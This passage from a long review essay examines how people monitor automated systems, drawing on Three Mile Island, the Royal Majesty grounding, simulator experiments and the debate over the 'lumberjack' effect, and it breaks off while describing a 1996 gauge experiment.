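At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. An operator who looked at the light could easily conclude that the valve was shut.

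The leak continued for about two hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a second valve further down the pipe. BTW Media, a technology news outlet, lists the signs available to them. The drain pipe beyond the valve was hotter than normal, radiation was rising in the building around the reactor, a sump there was filling with water, and the pressure of the cooling water was falling. Together these pointed to a leak, but the operators already knew that a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so a hot drain pipe was weaker evidence to them than it seems in hindsight.

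They also had to find these signs among many others. The President's Commission described a huge control panel with hundreds of alarms and some key indicators placed where the operators could not see them. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A shift supervisor testified to the Commission that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even before the accident. Operators also testified that a tag hanging on the panel covered the light for one of the emergency feedwater valves.

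Alarms that are always lit cause a different problem from the false alarms in the Bayes example. Each may correctly indicate a small fault. But when 52 are lit on an ordinary day, a lit alarm no longer shows that anything has changed, and the operator has to remember which ones were already lit.

Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the equipment. The commission found that the operators' inappropriate action was the main factor that turned the incident into a serious accident. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported at the time that the commission did not hold them entirely to blame. The commission also found that their training had left them unprepared. But White cites a 1984 study by Bignell and Fortune that blamed the disaster overwhelmingly on the failed valve and the way the control room presented information.

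The light is the strongest evidence for the ergonomic explanation because it misled operators who looked in the right place. But they had other evidence of a leak, and better-trained operators might have used it to identify the problem sooner.

### The Royal Majesty

In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable from the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. For more than 33 hours, the autopilot steered by these estimates, which did not allow for wind or current. The ship drifted off its route by about half a nautical mile an hour, until it was 17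 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the grounding cost about $7 million.

The receiver chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second, then showed "DR" and "SOL" in small characters on a screen three inches high. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected the louder external alarm it could have triggered.

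The console looked the same as before because the autopilot did not detect that anything had changed. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark. The manufacturer expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or an unchanging position.

One alarm should have caught a wrong position. It compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots could not reveal the error either.

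Earlier GPS problems had usually set off this loud alarm, so the officers had learned to treat its silence as a sign that all was well. The NTSB calls this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry for relying on a backup warning instead of the main indicator. The NTSB had found the same pattern in a 1987 airliner crash at Detroit, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system to tell them if the flaps and slats were wrongly set, instead of checking for themselves.

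On the last evening, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had several chances to discover the error without the automation's help.

| Time on 10 June 1995 | Available sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A buoy appears on radar where the chief officer expects the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | He does not confirm it by eye; it was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles west of the lanes |
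| About 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports but does nothing more |
| By 22:00 | The second buoy of the traffic lanes has not appeared | The second officer tells the captain he has seen it |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report but does nothing more |
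| 22:25 | The ship runs aground | |

Throughout the voyage, the ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, which calculates position using signals from radio stations on land. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two, since the growing difference would have been hard to miss.

Poor design explains the first day well, because the signs of the failure were brief or small and were in another room. It explains the last few hours less well, because by then lookouts were reporting lights that should not have been visible from the traffic lanes. The crew had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours, when the usual setting of three metres might have given up to 40 minutes' warning. Tiredness probably does not explain the second officer's inaction, as he testified that he had slept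 for about seven hours and napped for two hours before his watch.

A convincing display may have made the other evidence easier to dismiss. The console showed a detailed map with the ship on its planned route, and the second officer said he had reported seeing a buoy he had not seen because he had checked the GPS and the ship was on track. This is automation bias, and the design encouraged it by making an estimated position look the same as a satellite position.

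None of the officers had previously worked with an integrated bridge, which brings the navigation equipment together at one console, and the cruise line had also bought no formal training in it. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited the design, the training and the officers' overreliance on the automation. It recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and navigation systems that compare positions from independent receivers and warn the crew when the positions differ.

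### Testing better displays

Accident reports suggest that operators would do better if displays showed what the automation was doing, but confirming this takes an experiment. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports one, run with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Automation transparency is the principle that people should be able to directly observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals and effects.

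The first two experiments dealt with automation that acts on individual parts of a plant, such as controllers, protective functions and interlocks, which block unsafe combinations of actions. Crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible. In the third experiment, the automation took over the steps of operating procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The researchers did not find the same benefits in that experiment.

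The two positive results support the ergonomic explanation where it seems most plausible. At Three Mile Island, the operators lacked a simple fact about one component, which they could have acted on at once if they had known it. Automation that carries out a procedure is harder to monitor, because people have to follow a series of actions and judge whether each is right for the state of the plant. A display can show every action without making that judgement easier.

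Time pressure could also matter, and a transparent display would not remove it. In a study for the US nuclear regulator, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of automating emergency procedures in a simulated control room. One waited for the operator's consent, and the other went ahead unless the operator objected. The second sometimes made people feel more hurried and raised their workload, especially on simpler tasks.

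The third experiment used a different kind of automation and display from the first two, so transparency may be of little use for automated procedures, or the displays may have been poor. No one has tested either explanation directly. To tell which is right, researchers would have to try several displays with the same automated procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers not to assume that the transparency principle extends to automated procedures.

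### Working through the night

Working conditions affect monitoring even when the equipment is good. In a 2003 review, Simon Folkard and Philip Tucker estimated that accidents and injuries were about 30% more common on night shifts than on morning shifts. But their figures cover all kinds of industrial work, and most of these accidents had nothing to do with automation.

Smith and colleagues looked more directly at whether automation can support tired people. Military personnel trained to find threats on the seabed searched sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. The sessions began at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., half past midnight and 7 a.m. the next day. Each person searched without help in one of the first two sessions. In the other three, a computer drew dashed circles around objects that might be the main target, but it missed some targets and circled some harmless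 objects. The researchers analysed results from 36 people.

| | Rested, no circles | Rested, with circles | After midnight, with circles | Next morning, with circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Average time taken | 89 minutes | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

By the end, people were tired but found about the same share of targets as before. Their average rating on a nine-point sleepiness scale had risen from about 4 to 8. An alertness score calculated from wristband data had fallen from above 80 to 58, and scores below 70 count as impaired.

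The experiment cannot show whether the circles protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody searched without the circles while tired. Tired people might have done just as well without them, since the circles made no clear difference when people were rested. Practice may also have offset fatigue, because the tired sessions always came last and people were working faster by then. Each session also had only five main targets, too few to measure any one person's detection rate very precisely.

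A sleepless night had no apparent effect on the detection rate, but fatigue made people worse at judging whether their answers were right. By the last session, the accuracy of their confidence ratings had fallen from 0.75 to 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because they had become more confident about their false alarms. This could matter in practice because commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible threat.

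According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period. The limit is a reasonable precaution given the laboratory evidence on vigilance, but nobody has shown that 20 minutes is the right figure.

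### Standards, and the evidence behind them

Modern standards address many of these defects. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarms in industrial plants, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. The 52 permanently lit alarms at Three Mile Island would not have met this definition. Plant owners must also justify each alarm and give it a priority. A common benchmark is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, while more than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The crew at Three Mile Island faced a flood within minutes.

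Other standards deal with displays and control rooms. US nuclear rules written after Three Mile Island call for a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed. The US nuclear regulator reviews displays, controls and alarms against guidelines called NUREG-0700, and ISO 11064 covers the layout of control centres in general. International standards adopted in 2007 for ships' integrated navigation systems call for comparing position data from independent sources where available, a comparison the autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* did not make.

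Watkins and colleagues write that much of the US nuclear regulator's human factors guidance comes from research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and from experience of running plants. Only a limited amount comes from experiments in a nuclear setting, so the regulator set up its own simulator programme.

The case against poor ergonomics has a similar basis. Controlled comparisons provide fairly direct evidence that frequent false alarms make people respond less, and that showing the state of individual components helps crews. For brief alarms, hidden changes of mode, misleading status lights and displays in the wrong room, the evidence comes mainly from accidents, which again lack a baseline. For example, the NTSB cites a study of 100 accidents at sea in which poor equipment design contributed to a third, but accidents alone cannot show how common such equipment was on other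 ships.

This matters less for some defects than for others. Nobody needs an experiment to know that a light wired to the signal to close a valve cannot show that the valve has closed. Experiments are more useful where a remedy might cause new problems. An alarm that sounds until someone silences it would have alerted the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, but dozens of such alarms in a control room could be unbearable during an emergency.

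### The airport screeners who did well

Airport X-ray screeners have a reported detection rate of more than 90%, which seems to contradict the idea that bad conditions lead to poor detection. White takes this figure from the 1996 chapter *Monitoring Of Automated Systems*. It probably originated in FAA tests, which *Review of the Literature Related to Screening Airline Passenger Baggage* (Lofaro, Gibb and colleagues, 1994) describes. In those tests, screeners across the country found "slightly over 90 percent" of the test weapons.

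The tests were easy. Typically, an inspector posing as a passenger put a bundle of imitation dynamite, tied to a large clock with wires attached, in a bag with little effort to hide it. Screeners at most airports knew the inspectors by sight, so they often realised they were being tested. Lofaro and colleagues thought the detection rate should be near 100% under these conditions, which makes 90% look rather poor.

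In 2,419 earlier tests at 28 large airports in late 1986, screeners detected about 80% of test objects on average, but only 34% at one site. The later improvement may mean that screening got better, or that screeners had learned to recognise the test objects. Vosburgh, a critic cited in the review, argued in 1993 that most screeners would probably not recognise a real bomb, because they trained mainly on objects like those in the tests.

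Real weapons were also much rarer than test weapons. In the second half of 1989, US screeners checked more than 535 million people and found 1,464 firearms, about one for every 365,000 people, and missed an unknown number. A screener who recognises the inspector in the queue knows that a weapon is probably coming, so the test doesn't reproduce the rarity that makes the real job hard.

Other assessments were less favorable. The National Research Council's *Airline Passenger Security Screening* (1996) called poor operator performance "a principal weakness" of passenger screening. *Humans Are Still the Critical Factor in Aviation Security* (Krüger and Suchan, 2015) described the results of recent unannounced tests by the German Federal Police as alarming.

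The screeners' record is therefore not evidence that people can detect threats well in bad conditions. It also doesn't show that the conditions caused the misses, because none of these tests compared screeners who had better pay, hours or displays with screeners who had worse. Comparing conditions across the airports tested in 1986 would have been a good start, since their detection rates differed widely. If the site that found 34% of the weapons had longer shifts or worse equipment than the others, that would have been some evidence for the ergonomic explanation. If its conditions were the same as at the best sites, the cause probably lay elsewhere.

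## Highly autonomous systems: watching instead of controlling

Even with good displays and reasonable hours, an operator may monitor badly because the machine does the whole job and she only watches. This can harm her monitoring in two ways that people often confuse. She immediately loses the feedback that comes from acting on the system, so she knows less about what it is doing now. Over months, her skill at the task may also fade from lack of practice. A minute after engaging the autopilot, a pilot with 20 years of hand flying is as skilled as ever, but she no longer feels how the aircraft responds to her. The immediate loss is easier to study because it should show up within a single session.

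### What a controller learns by acting

An operator who fills a tank by hand turns up the pump and expects the water to rise by a certain amount. If it rises less, she has reason to suspect a leak or a stuck valve, so each adjustment also tests the system. Someone watching an automatic controller do the same job sees the same water level but has made no prediction, so a slow rise is less likely to surprise her.

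The controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose the pump normally delivers 4 litres a minute and can deliver at most 10, and a leak begins and grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. The controller turns up the pump to match, so the level stays steady for six minutes. Then the pump reaches its limit and the level starts to fall, when the leak is already 6 litres a minute. A person working the pump by hand would have had to keep turning it up and would probably have wondered why. A person watching the controller could notice the increase only if a display showed the pump's output and she looked at it.

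In *The Internal Model* (1978), Kessel and Wickens used "internal model" to mean a person's sense of how a system normally behaves. They expected people in control to have a more consistent internal model. People in control can also test a suspicion by moving the controls, and they can feel the system as well as see it. But people watching an autopilot have less work to do, and they may see a fault more easily if the autopilot does not adapt to it. It is therefore not obvious who should detect more failures.

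### Noticing a change in the controls

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, compared monitoring and controlling in 18 people. Their 1978 report appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. A target moved around a small screen on a partly predictable path, and a cursor had to follow it. Some participants steered the cursor with a stick, while others watched a simulated autopilot steer it.

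The experimenters changed how the cursor responded to the stick about five times in each 150-second trial. Normally, the stick's position strongly affected the cursor's speed. After the change, it mostly set the cursor's acceleration, so whoever was steering had to anticipate much further ahead to control it. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they missed it, the cursor's response began returning to normal after six seconds.

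The people who steered noticed the changes sooner and more accurately (p < .001 on a score combining speed and accuracy). After three days, six people switched from steering to watching, six from watching to steering, and the other six continued to watch.

This switch helps to separate the immediate effect of control from the effect of practice. In the second half of the experiment, each group had already spent three days in the other role. The people steering still detected changes better than those watching (p < .05), though their advantage was smaller than before. Since both groups had experience of steering, much of the remaining advantage probably came from being in control at the time.

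Practice at steering also seemed to make people better at watching. Those who had steered first did better than those who had started by watching, although with six people in each group the difference was only just significant. Three days of watching did not make people better at it, and gave those who then steered only a brief advantage.

One comparison does not fit the idea that steering makes people better watchers. In an earlier experiment by Kessel and Wickens, everyone had both steered and watched, yet their performance as watchers was almost identical to that of people who had never steered. However, people who only steered detected changes much better than people who had alternated between the roles. The researchers suggested that those who alternated had come to rely on what they saw and paid too little attention to what they felt.

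The controllers' advantage in detecting failures does not seem to depend on the stick's resistance. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment in which Kessel and Wickens gave people a stick with either 520 grams of resistance or none. Removing the resistance did not make people worse at detecting failures. They could still feel where their hands were, so the experiment does not rule out touch. But the advantage may come mainly from controllers knowing what they have just tried to make the cursor do.

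### When pilots did better by watching

Professional pilots showed the opposite result in a simulated landing. Ephrath and Curry (1977) varied which parts of the approach the pilots flew by hand in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*. Pilots detected a failure significantly faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected axis, such as the aircraft's left-right position, than when they were flying it by hand. According to Gawron, the 15 pilots missed failures only in axes they were flying by hand.

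In 1981, the engineer William Rouse suggested a way to reconcile these findings. He thought that controlling a system helps a person detect failures if the task provides useful clues and leaves her enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds to her work. Steering a cursor meets both conditions, whereas flying an aircraft towards a runway in poor visibility may leave little attention to spare. Gawron finds this explanation plausible, and it fits the results well, although Rouse proposed it after seeing several of them.

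A recent experiment suggests the type of fault also matters. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 professional pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. Each pilot faced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. Pilots noticed the engine failure after an average of about 20 seconds in either case. They noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .058).

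The engine failure appeared on the instruments, and 13 of the 20 pilots on autopilot first noticed it there. Automation may have left them more time to scan the instruments, which would have made up for the feedback they lost. The instruments did not clearly show the ice. It made the nose rise, and the autopilot corrected by moving the control column forward, much as the tank controller corrected for the leak. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed the problem only when the aircraft began to stall, or lose lift, compared with two flying by hand.

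Touching the column seems to have helped pilots notice the ice. Two of the 13 pilots who had their hands on it while the autopilot was flying discovered the ice only at the stall, compared with six of the seven who did not. On average, those with their hands on the column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more alert ones may have been more likely to hold the column. Even so, controls that move with the autopilot probably give a watcher some of the information that a person flying by hand gets. Some newer aircraft have controls that do not move this way.

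The two pilots who noticed the ice late while flying by hand had apparently been correcting for it without realising. People's own corrections can therefore hide a fault from them, just as an autopilot's can. Controlling a system by hand gives a person information about a fault, but she still has to notice that her corrections are unusual.

### Taking over from a decision aid

Automation can take over thinking as well as steering, for example by choosing a route. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studied people who navigated with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the expert system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while using the system.

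Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing of information. Someone who plans a route herself has to compare the options and remember why she rejected some of them. If a machine recommends a route, she may read the same information without doing that work, and then have to start from the beginning when the machine fails. This could happen even if she never looks away from the screen, so more frequent checking would not necessarily prevent it.

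The effects of automation may depend on which part of a task the machine does. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people with various combinations of human and automated work. People benefited most when the machine carried out the chosen action, but only while it worked normally. When it failed, they had more trouble recovering because they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness, so giving a machine more decisions does not always leave people knowing less.

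### Flying half of the landing

If control gives people useful feedback but also takes attention, automating only part of a task may work best. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues tested this at NASA with 60 non-pilots. They studied inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected but clearly visible because one's attention is elsewhere.

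Each person completed the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice. One group flew the whole approach by hand, another steered while automation controlled the speed, and a third watched the automation do both. About ten seconds before touchdown on the first landing, a truck drove onto the runway. On the second, a small aircraft flew across just above the runway. The simulation stopped before any collision, and the researchers asked people what they had seen.

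| What the person did | Missed the truck | Missed the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Steered and controlled speed | 15 of 20 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Steered while automation controlled speed | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Watched automation do both | 17 of 20 (85%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

Kennedy and colleagues reported that people with partial automation were significantly more likely to notice the truck than people with full automation or none. A simple test on these counts gives clear support for the difference from full automation (p ≈ .02) but weaker support for the difference from no automation (p ≈ .10). People rated the landing most demanding when they flew it all by hand and least demanding when they only watched, so the result is consistent with the idea that too much and too little work can both impair attention.

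Results from the second landing suggest that the two groups who did badly had different problems. Everyone had learned from the questions after the first landing that objects on the runway mattered. Of the people who had missed the truck, eight who only watched then noticed the aircraft, compared with two who flew by hand. The watchers also rated the second landing as more demanding than the first, presumably because they were now searching harder. They had attention to spare during the first landing but had not used it well, whereas the people flying by hand may have had little left.

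However, a reminder may not work for long. The second landing took only five minutes and came soon after the questions. When Mackworth urged his volunteers to pay attention, they did no better over two hours. Experienced pilots would also find hand flying easier than the volunteers in the landing study did, so they might notice more while doing it.

The automation in this experiment never failed, and the danger came from outside the aircraft. The results are therefore better evidence of how automation affects people's general alertness than of whether they will catch its mistakes. Eye measurements suggest that alertness mattered. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, found that people with more dilated pupils, a common sign of mental effort, were more likely to notice an obstruction on the runway. But effort alone does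 not explain the group results, because the people flying by hand worked hardest and mostly missed the truck.

### The lumberjack prediction

"Degree of automation" means how much of a task a machine does without the person. Researchers usually divide the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The degree is higher if the machine does more of the work within a stage or takes over later stages. A device that highlights a blocked artery has a low degree of automation, one that recommends where to cut has a higher one, and one that makes the cut has a higher one still.

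In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect that as the degree of automation rises, people should perform better with less effort while the automation works. But they should also have less situation awareness, and perform worse when the automation fails. The researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", from the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

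Even if this is true, less automation isn't necessarily better. In an invented example, people using a modest aid get 90% of cases right when it works and 70% when it fails. With a more powerful aid, they get 95% right when it works but only 40% when it fails. If all errors are equally bad, the powerful aid is better unless it fails in more than one case in seven. If an error made during a failure does 100 times as much harm as one made while the aid is working, the modest aid is better once failures exceed about one case in 600.

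Onnasch and colleagues tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared different degrees of automation and measured people's normal performance on the automated task, as well as their performance after an unexpected failure, their situation awareness before one, or both. The results matched all four parts of the prediction, although the reduction in workload was less pronounced than the gain in normal performance. The harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to help choose actions.

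The meta-analysis's main weakness was the lack of professional operators in realistic settings. Wickens and colleagues, some of whom worked on the meta-analysis, acknowledge this and say that few such studies were available in 2013. Laboratory volunteers often have about an hour to learn an unfamiliar task, so they may depend heavily on the practice they get during the experiment. A professional who already understands the plant might lose much less by watching instead of controlling.

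### Nuclear operators who did not show the trade-off

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire nuclear plant. Each crew carried out procedures without automation and with three increasing degrees of help from a computer system.

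In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing pressure-relief valves. One of them stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the automated procedure could not continue. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate valve on the same line. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then brought the faulty valve back into use, and so did a later automatic reactor shutdown. The valve and disturbance varied between scenarios.

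Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation (p = .01 for the trend), contrary to the lumberjack prediction that crews with more automation would have less awareness and handle the fault worse. The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, performance in dealing with the fault, or workload. However, the operators thought that more automation made it harder to work with the system and left them further out of the loop.

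In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning had already described three other nuclear simulator studies that gave the lumberjack idea little support. In a 2009 study, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the data for signs that operators had lost track of events and found 17 probable episodes. After experts examined these episodes, the researchers concluded that performance had not dropped as expected.

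In an earlier experiment with automated procedures, people worked more efficiently during normal operation (p < .014), but the experiment found no effect of automation on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. The predicted benefit therefore appeared without the predicted loss. However, the reported statistics imply only six participants, most of them engineers working alone, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss.

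In the remaining study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios by degree of automation, using records of what the automatic devices did and how long they were active. They found they could justify almost any ranking by changing how they calculated it. A plant has hundreds of automatic devices, and several may start or stop during one event, so "more automated" has no single meaning. Designers would struggle to apply the lumberjack prediction if they could not tell which of two systems was more automated.

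### Whether the nuclear experiment was a fair test

Wickens and colleagues replied that the computerised procedure had kept working when the valve failed. A system that helps people manage faults might help more as it does more, as long as it keeps working. They argued that to test the lumberjack prediction, the procedure system itself should have made an error or become unavailable. Endsley, who otherwise took their side in 2024, disagreed. She thought the stuck valve was typical of the problems real automation runs into.

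Both points have some merit. In the experiment, the automation could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew had to deal with a fault it could not solve. But the procedure stopped, which gave them good reason to look for a problem. Their job would have been harder if the system had wrongly reported the valve closed and moved on to the next step, because they would have had to discover the error themselves.

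The critics also questioned whether awareness had risen. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight measurements, such as pressures or temperatures, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators might have worked out what was important only by the end of the scenario.

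In their 2024 rejoinder, the two nuclear researchers said that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep it in mind and were not just reconstructing it afterwards. They added that no measure of awareness was properly validated for this kind of work. Their reply reasonably answers Endsley's worry about timing, but it does less to answer the objection from Wickens and colleagues, because judging which measurements matter is different from knowing their values. The result is therefore better evidence that automation did not impair operators' understanding of the situation than that it improved their knowledge of the plant's current state.

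Eight crews are also too few to rule out a moderate loss of performance. Comparing two conditions with eight crews gives an 80% chance of detecting only a large effect, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or performance (p = .70). They reported a power of 0.94 for this larger analysis, which is the chance of detecting an effect of some assumed size. This makes a large loss less likely, but the range of effects compatible with the data would be more informative than the p-values.

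Wickens and colleagues thought the crews' opinions deserved more weight, since the crews had said that higher degrees of automation left them out of the loop. According to the rejoinder, unfamiliarity with the system or a dislike of automation could explain those ratings. That is possible, but the same caution should apply to ratings that favour automation. The ratings are a reason to examine how the crews worked with the system, but they cannot replace a measured loss of performance.

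The experiment also did not measure performance during normal running. It could test whether automation made people worse at handling a fault, but not the full predicted trade-off, in which automation also improves normal running.

The two sides also disagreed about how much one null result should count. Endsley argued that the lumberjack effect is a tendency, so a few exceptions do not refute it. She also cited 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation and classified 58% of them as problems of situation awareness or being out of the loop, but these records also lack a baseline. The nuclear researchers replied that the prediction was stated as general, so its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or say where it does not apply.

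In their 2018 review, Jamieson and Skraaning recorded no effect of automation in Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers. But Endsley pointed out that the 20 controllers had performed better with a working aid than without one (p = .01), and somewhat worse with a failing aid than without one (p = .14). The second result is in the predicted direction but is too uncertain to be strong evidence for either side.

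### What could explain the conflict

Jamieson and Skraaning's argument most naturally suggests professional expertise as the explanation. Operators with years of experience may be able to work out the state of a plant from a few readings, even if they have not been controlling it. But expertise does not remove the problem in every setting. The trained pilots in Galster and Parasuraman's experiment also monitored worse with automation, and eight of the pilots studied by van den Eijkel and colleagues did not notice the ice until the stall.

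Teamwork could hide a decline in monitoring that would be obvious in people working alone. Suppose automation raises each operator's chance of missing a fault from 20% to 40%. If three operators watch independently and one detection is enough, the crew's chance of missing it rises from 0.8% to 6.4%. The 20-point difference between individuals shrinks to less than 6 points between crews, which would take far more data to detect. Real crews do not watch independently, and on Flight 401 everyone became absorbed in the same light, so the protection is probably smaller. Still, a study that finds no effect on crews does not show that each member monitored well.

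The crews may also have had more to keep them involved than many laboratory volunteers did, because they had to follow procedures, respond to disturbances and talk to one another. Endsley suggested that a lack of competing tasks might have protected them, but the nuclear researchers replied that the crews had dealt with several problems at once. If so, low workload is not a good explanation for the null result. The work may instead have kept them thinking about the plant, as steering kept some of the NASA volunteers involved in the landing. Clear displays could have had a similar effect.

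The type of failure seems at least as important as expertise. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when an autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 when it slowly steered the wrong way. The pilots had the same role in both cases, but the wrong steering gave them much more to notice. An automated procedure similarly draws attention to a problem when it stops at a stuck valve, but not when it carries on with false information.

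Researchers could test this in the nuclear simulator by making the procedure system skip a step or report that an open valve is closed. They would need to test licensed crews and individual operators on both this hidden error and an obvious stoppage, at several degrees of automation. If crews noticed the hidden error later as automation increased but handled the stoppage equally well, the type of failure would explain much of the disagreement. If individuals performed worse as automation increased but crews did not, teamwork would be the better explanation.

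## Little manual practice: losing the skill that monitoring needs

Licensed nuclear operators have years of experience, which may be why automation did them so little harm in the simulator. In 1983, Bainbridge thought that once machines did most of the work, operators would gradually lose the skills that come from such experience, and their successors would never acquire them.

### Bainbridge's argument

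Bainbridge starts from the premise that people keep a skill only by using it. When experienced operators move an industrial process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct too far and make the output swing around the target. Someone who has watched a controller for years may go back to working like a beginner, because judging how much to adjust, and when, depends especially on practice.

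Knowledge also depends on practice, because people easily recall only what they use often. A school subject, for example, is hard to remember years after the exam. Bainbridge also thought that operators come to understand a process by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching alone would not give them knowledge they could use.

Her next premise is that automation takes this practice away. If an automatic controller works well, its operator may not adjust anything for months. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, and may then have to do unusual things to control the process. This requires an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but the opposite is true.

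Improving the automation can leave the operator less prepared to take over, because she intervenes less often and so gets less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where operators rarely step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

She also noted a concern that the automated plants of her time, supervised by people who had once run them by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, a newly automated plant could have a good record for decades that would be a poor guide to its safety after the former manual operators retired.

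Bainbridge offered little data for these claims. The comparison between experienced operators and beginners shows that skill matters, but it doesn't show how fast skill fades or how much practice automation removes.

### Why noticing a fault takes skill

Lost skill can affect monitoring as well as taking over. Bainbridge considered whether an unskilled person could watch the process and call an expert when necessary. One difficulty is that the person watching has to know what the process should be doing. In a batch process, the temperature may have to rise, hold steady and fall over several hours, so a reading that is right at ten o'clock can be wrong at noon. The expert may also be out of practice when called.

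Skill also helps an operator interpret what she sees when she intervenes. If she opens a valve and the pressure swings wildly, there may be a fault, or she may have opened the valve too far. An operator who is well practiced can usually rule out her own handling of the valve as the cause.

Practice cannot solve every problem. When a computer makes decisions faster and using more information than a person could, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement of the results may not be good enough either.

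Some problems take much more skill to detect than others. In the gauge experiments, volunteers with no flying experience caught over 75% of malfunctions by hand after a few minutes' practice. But it can take years to learn to recognise that an altimeter is slightly wrong or that a patch of bowel is abnormal. Bainbridge's argument should apply mainly to tasks like these.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

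The main evidence that manual work improves later monitoring is a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people did the gauge task for three half-hour sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took over only if they had been catching too few failures. The remaining participants never took over.

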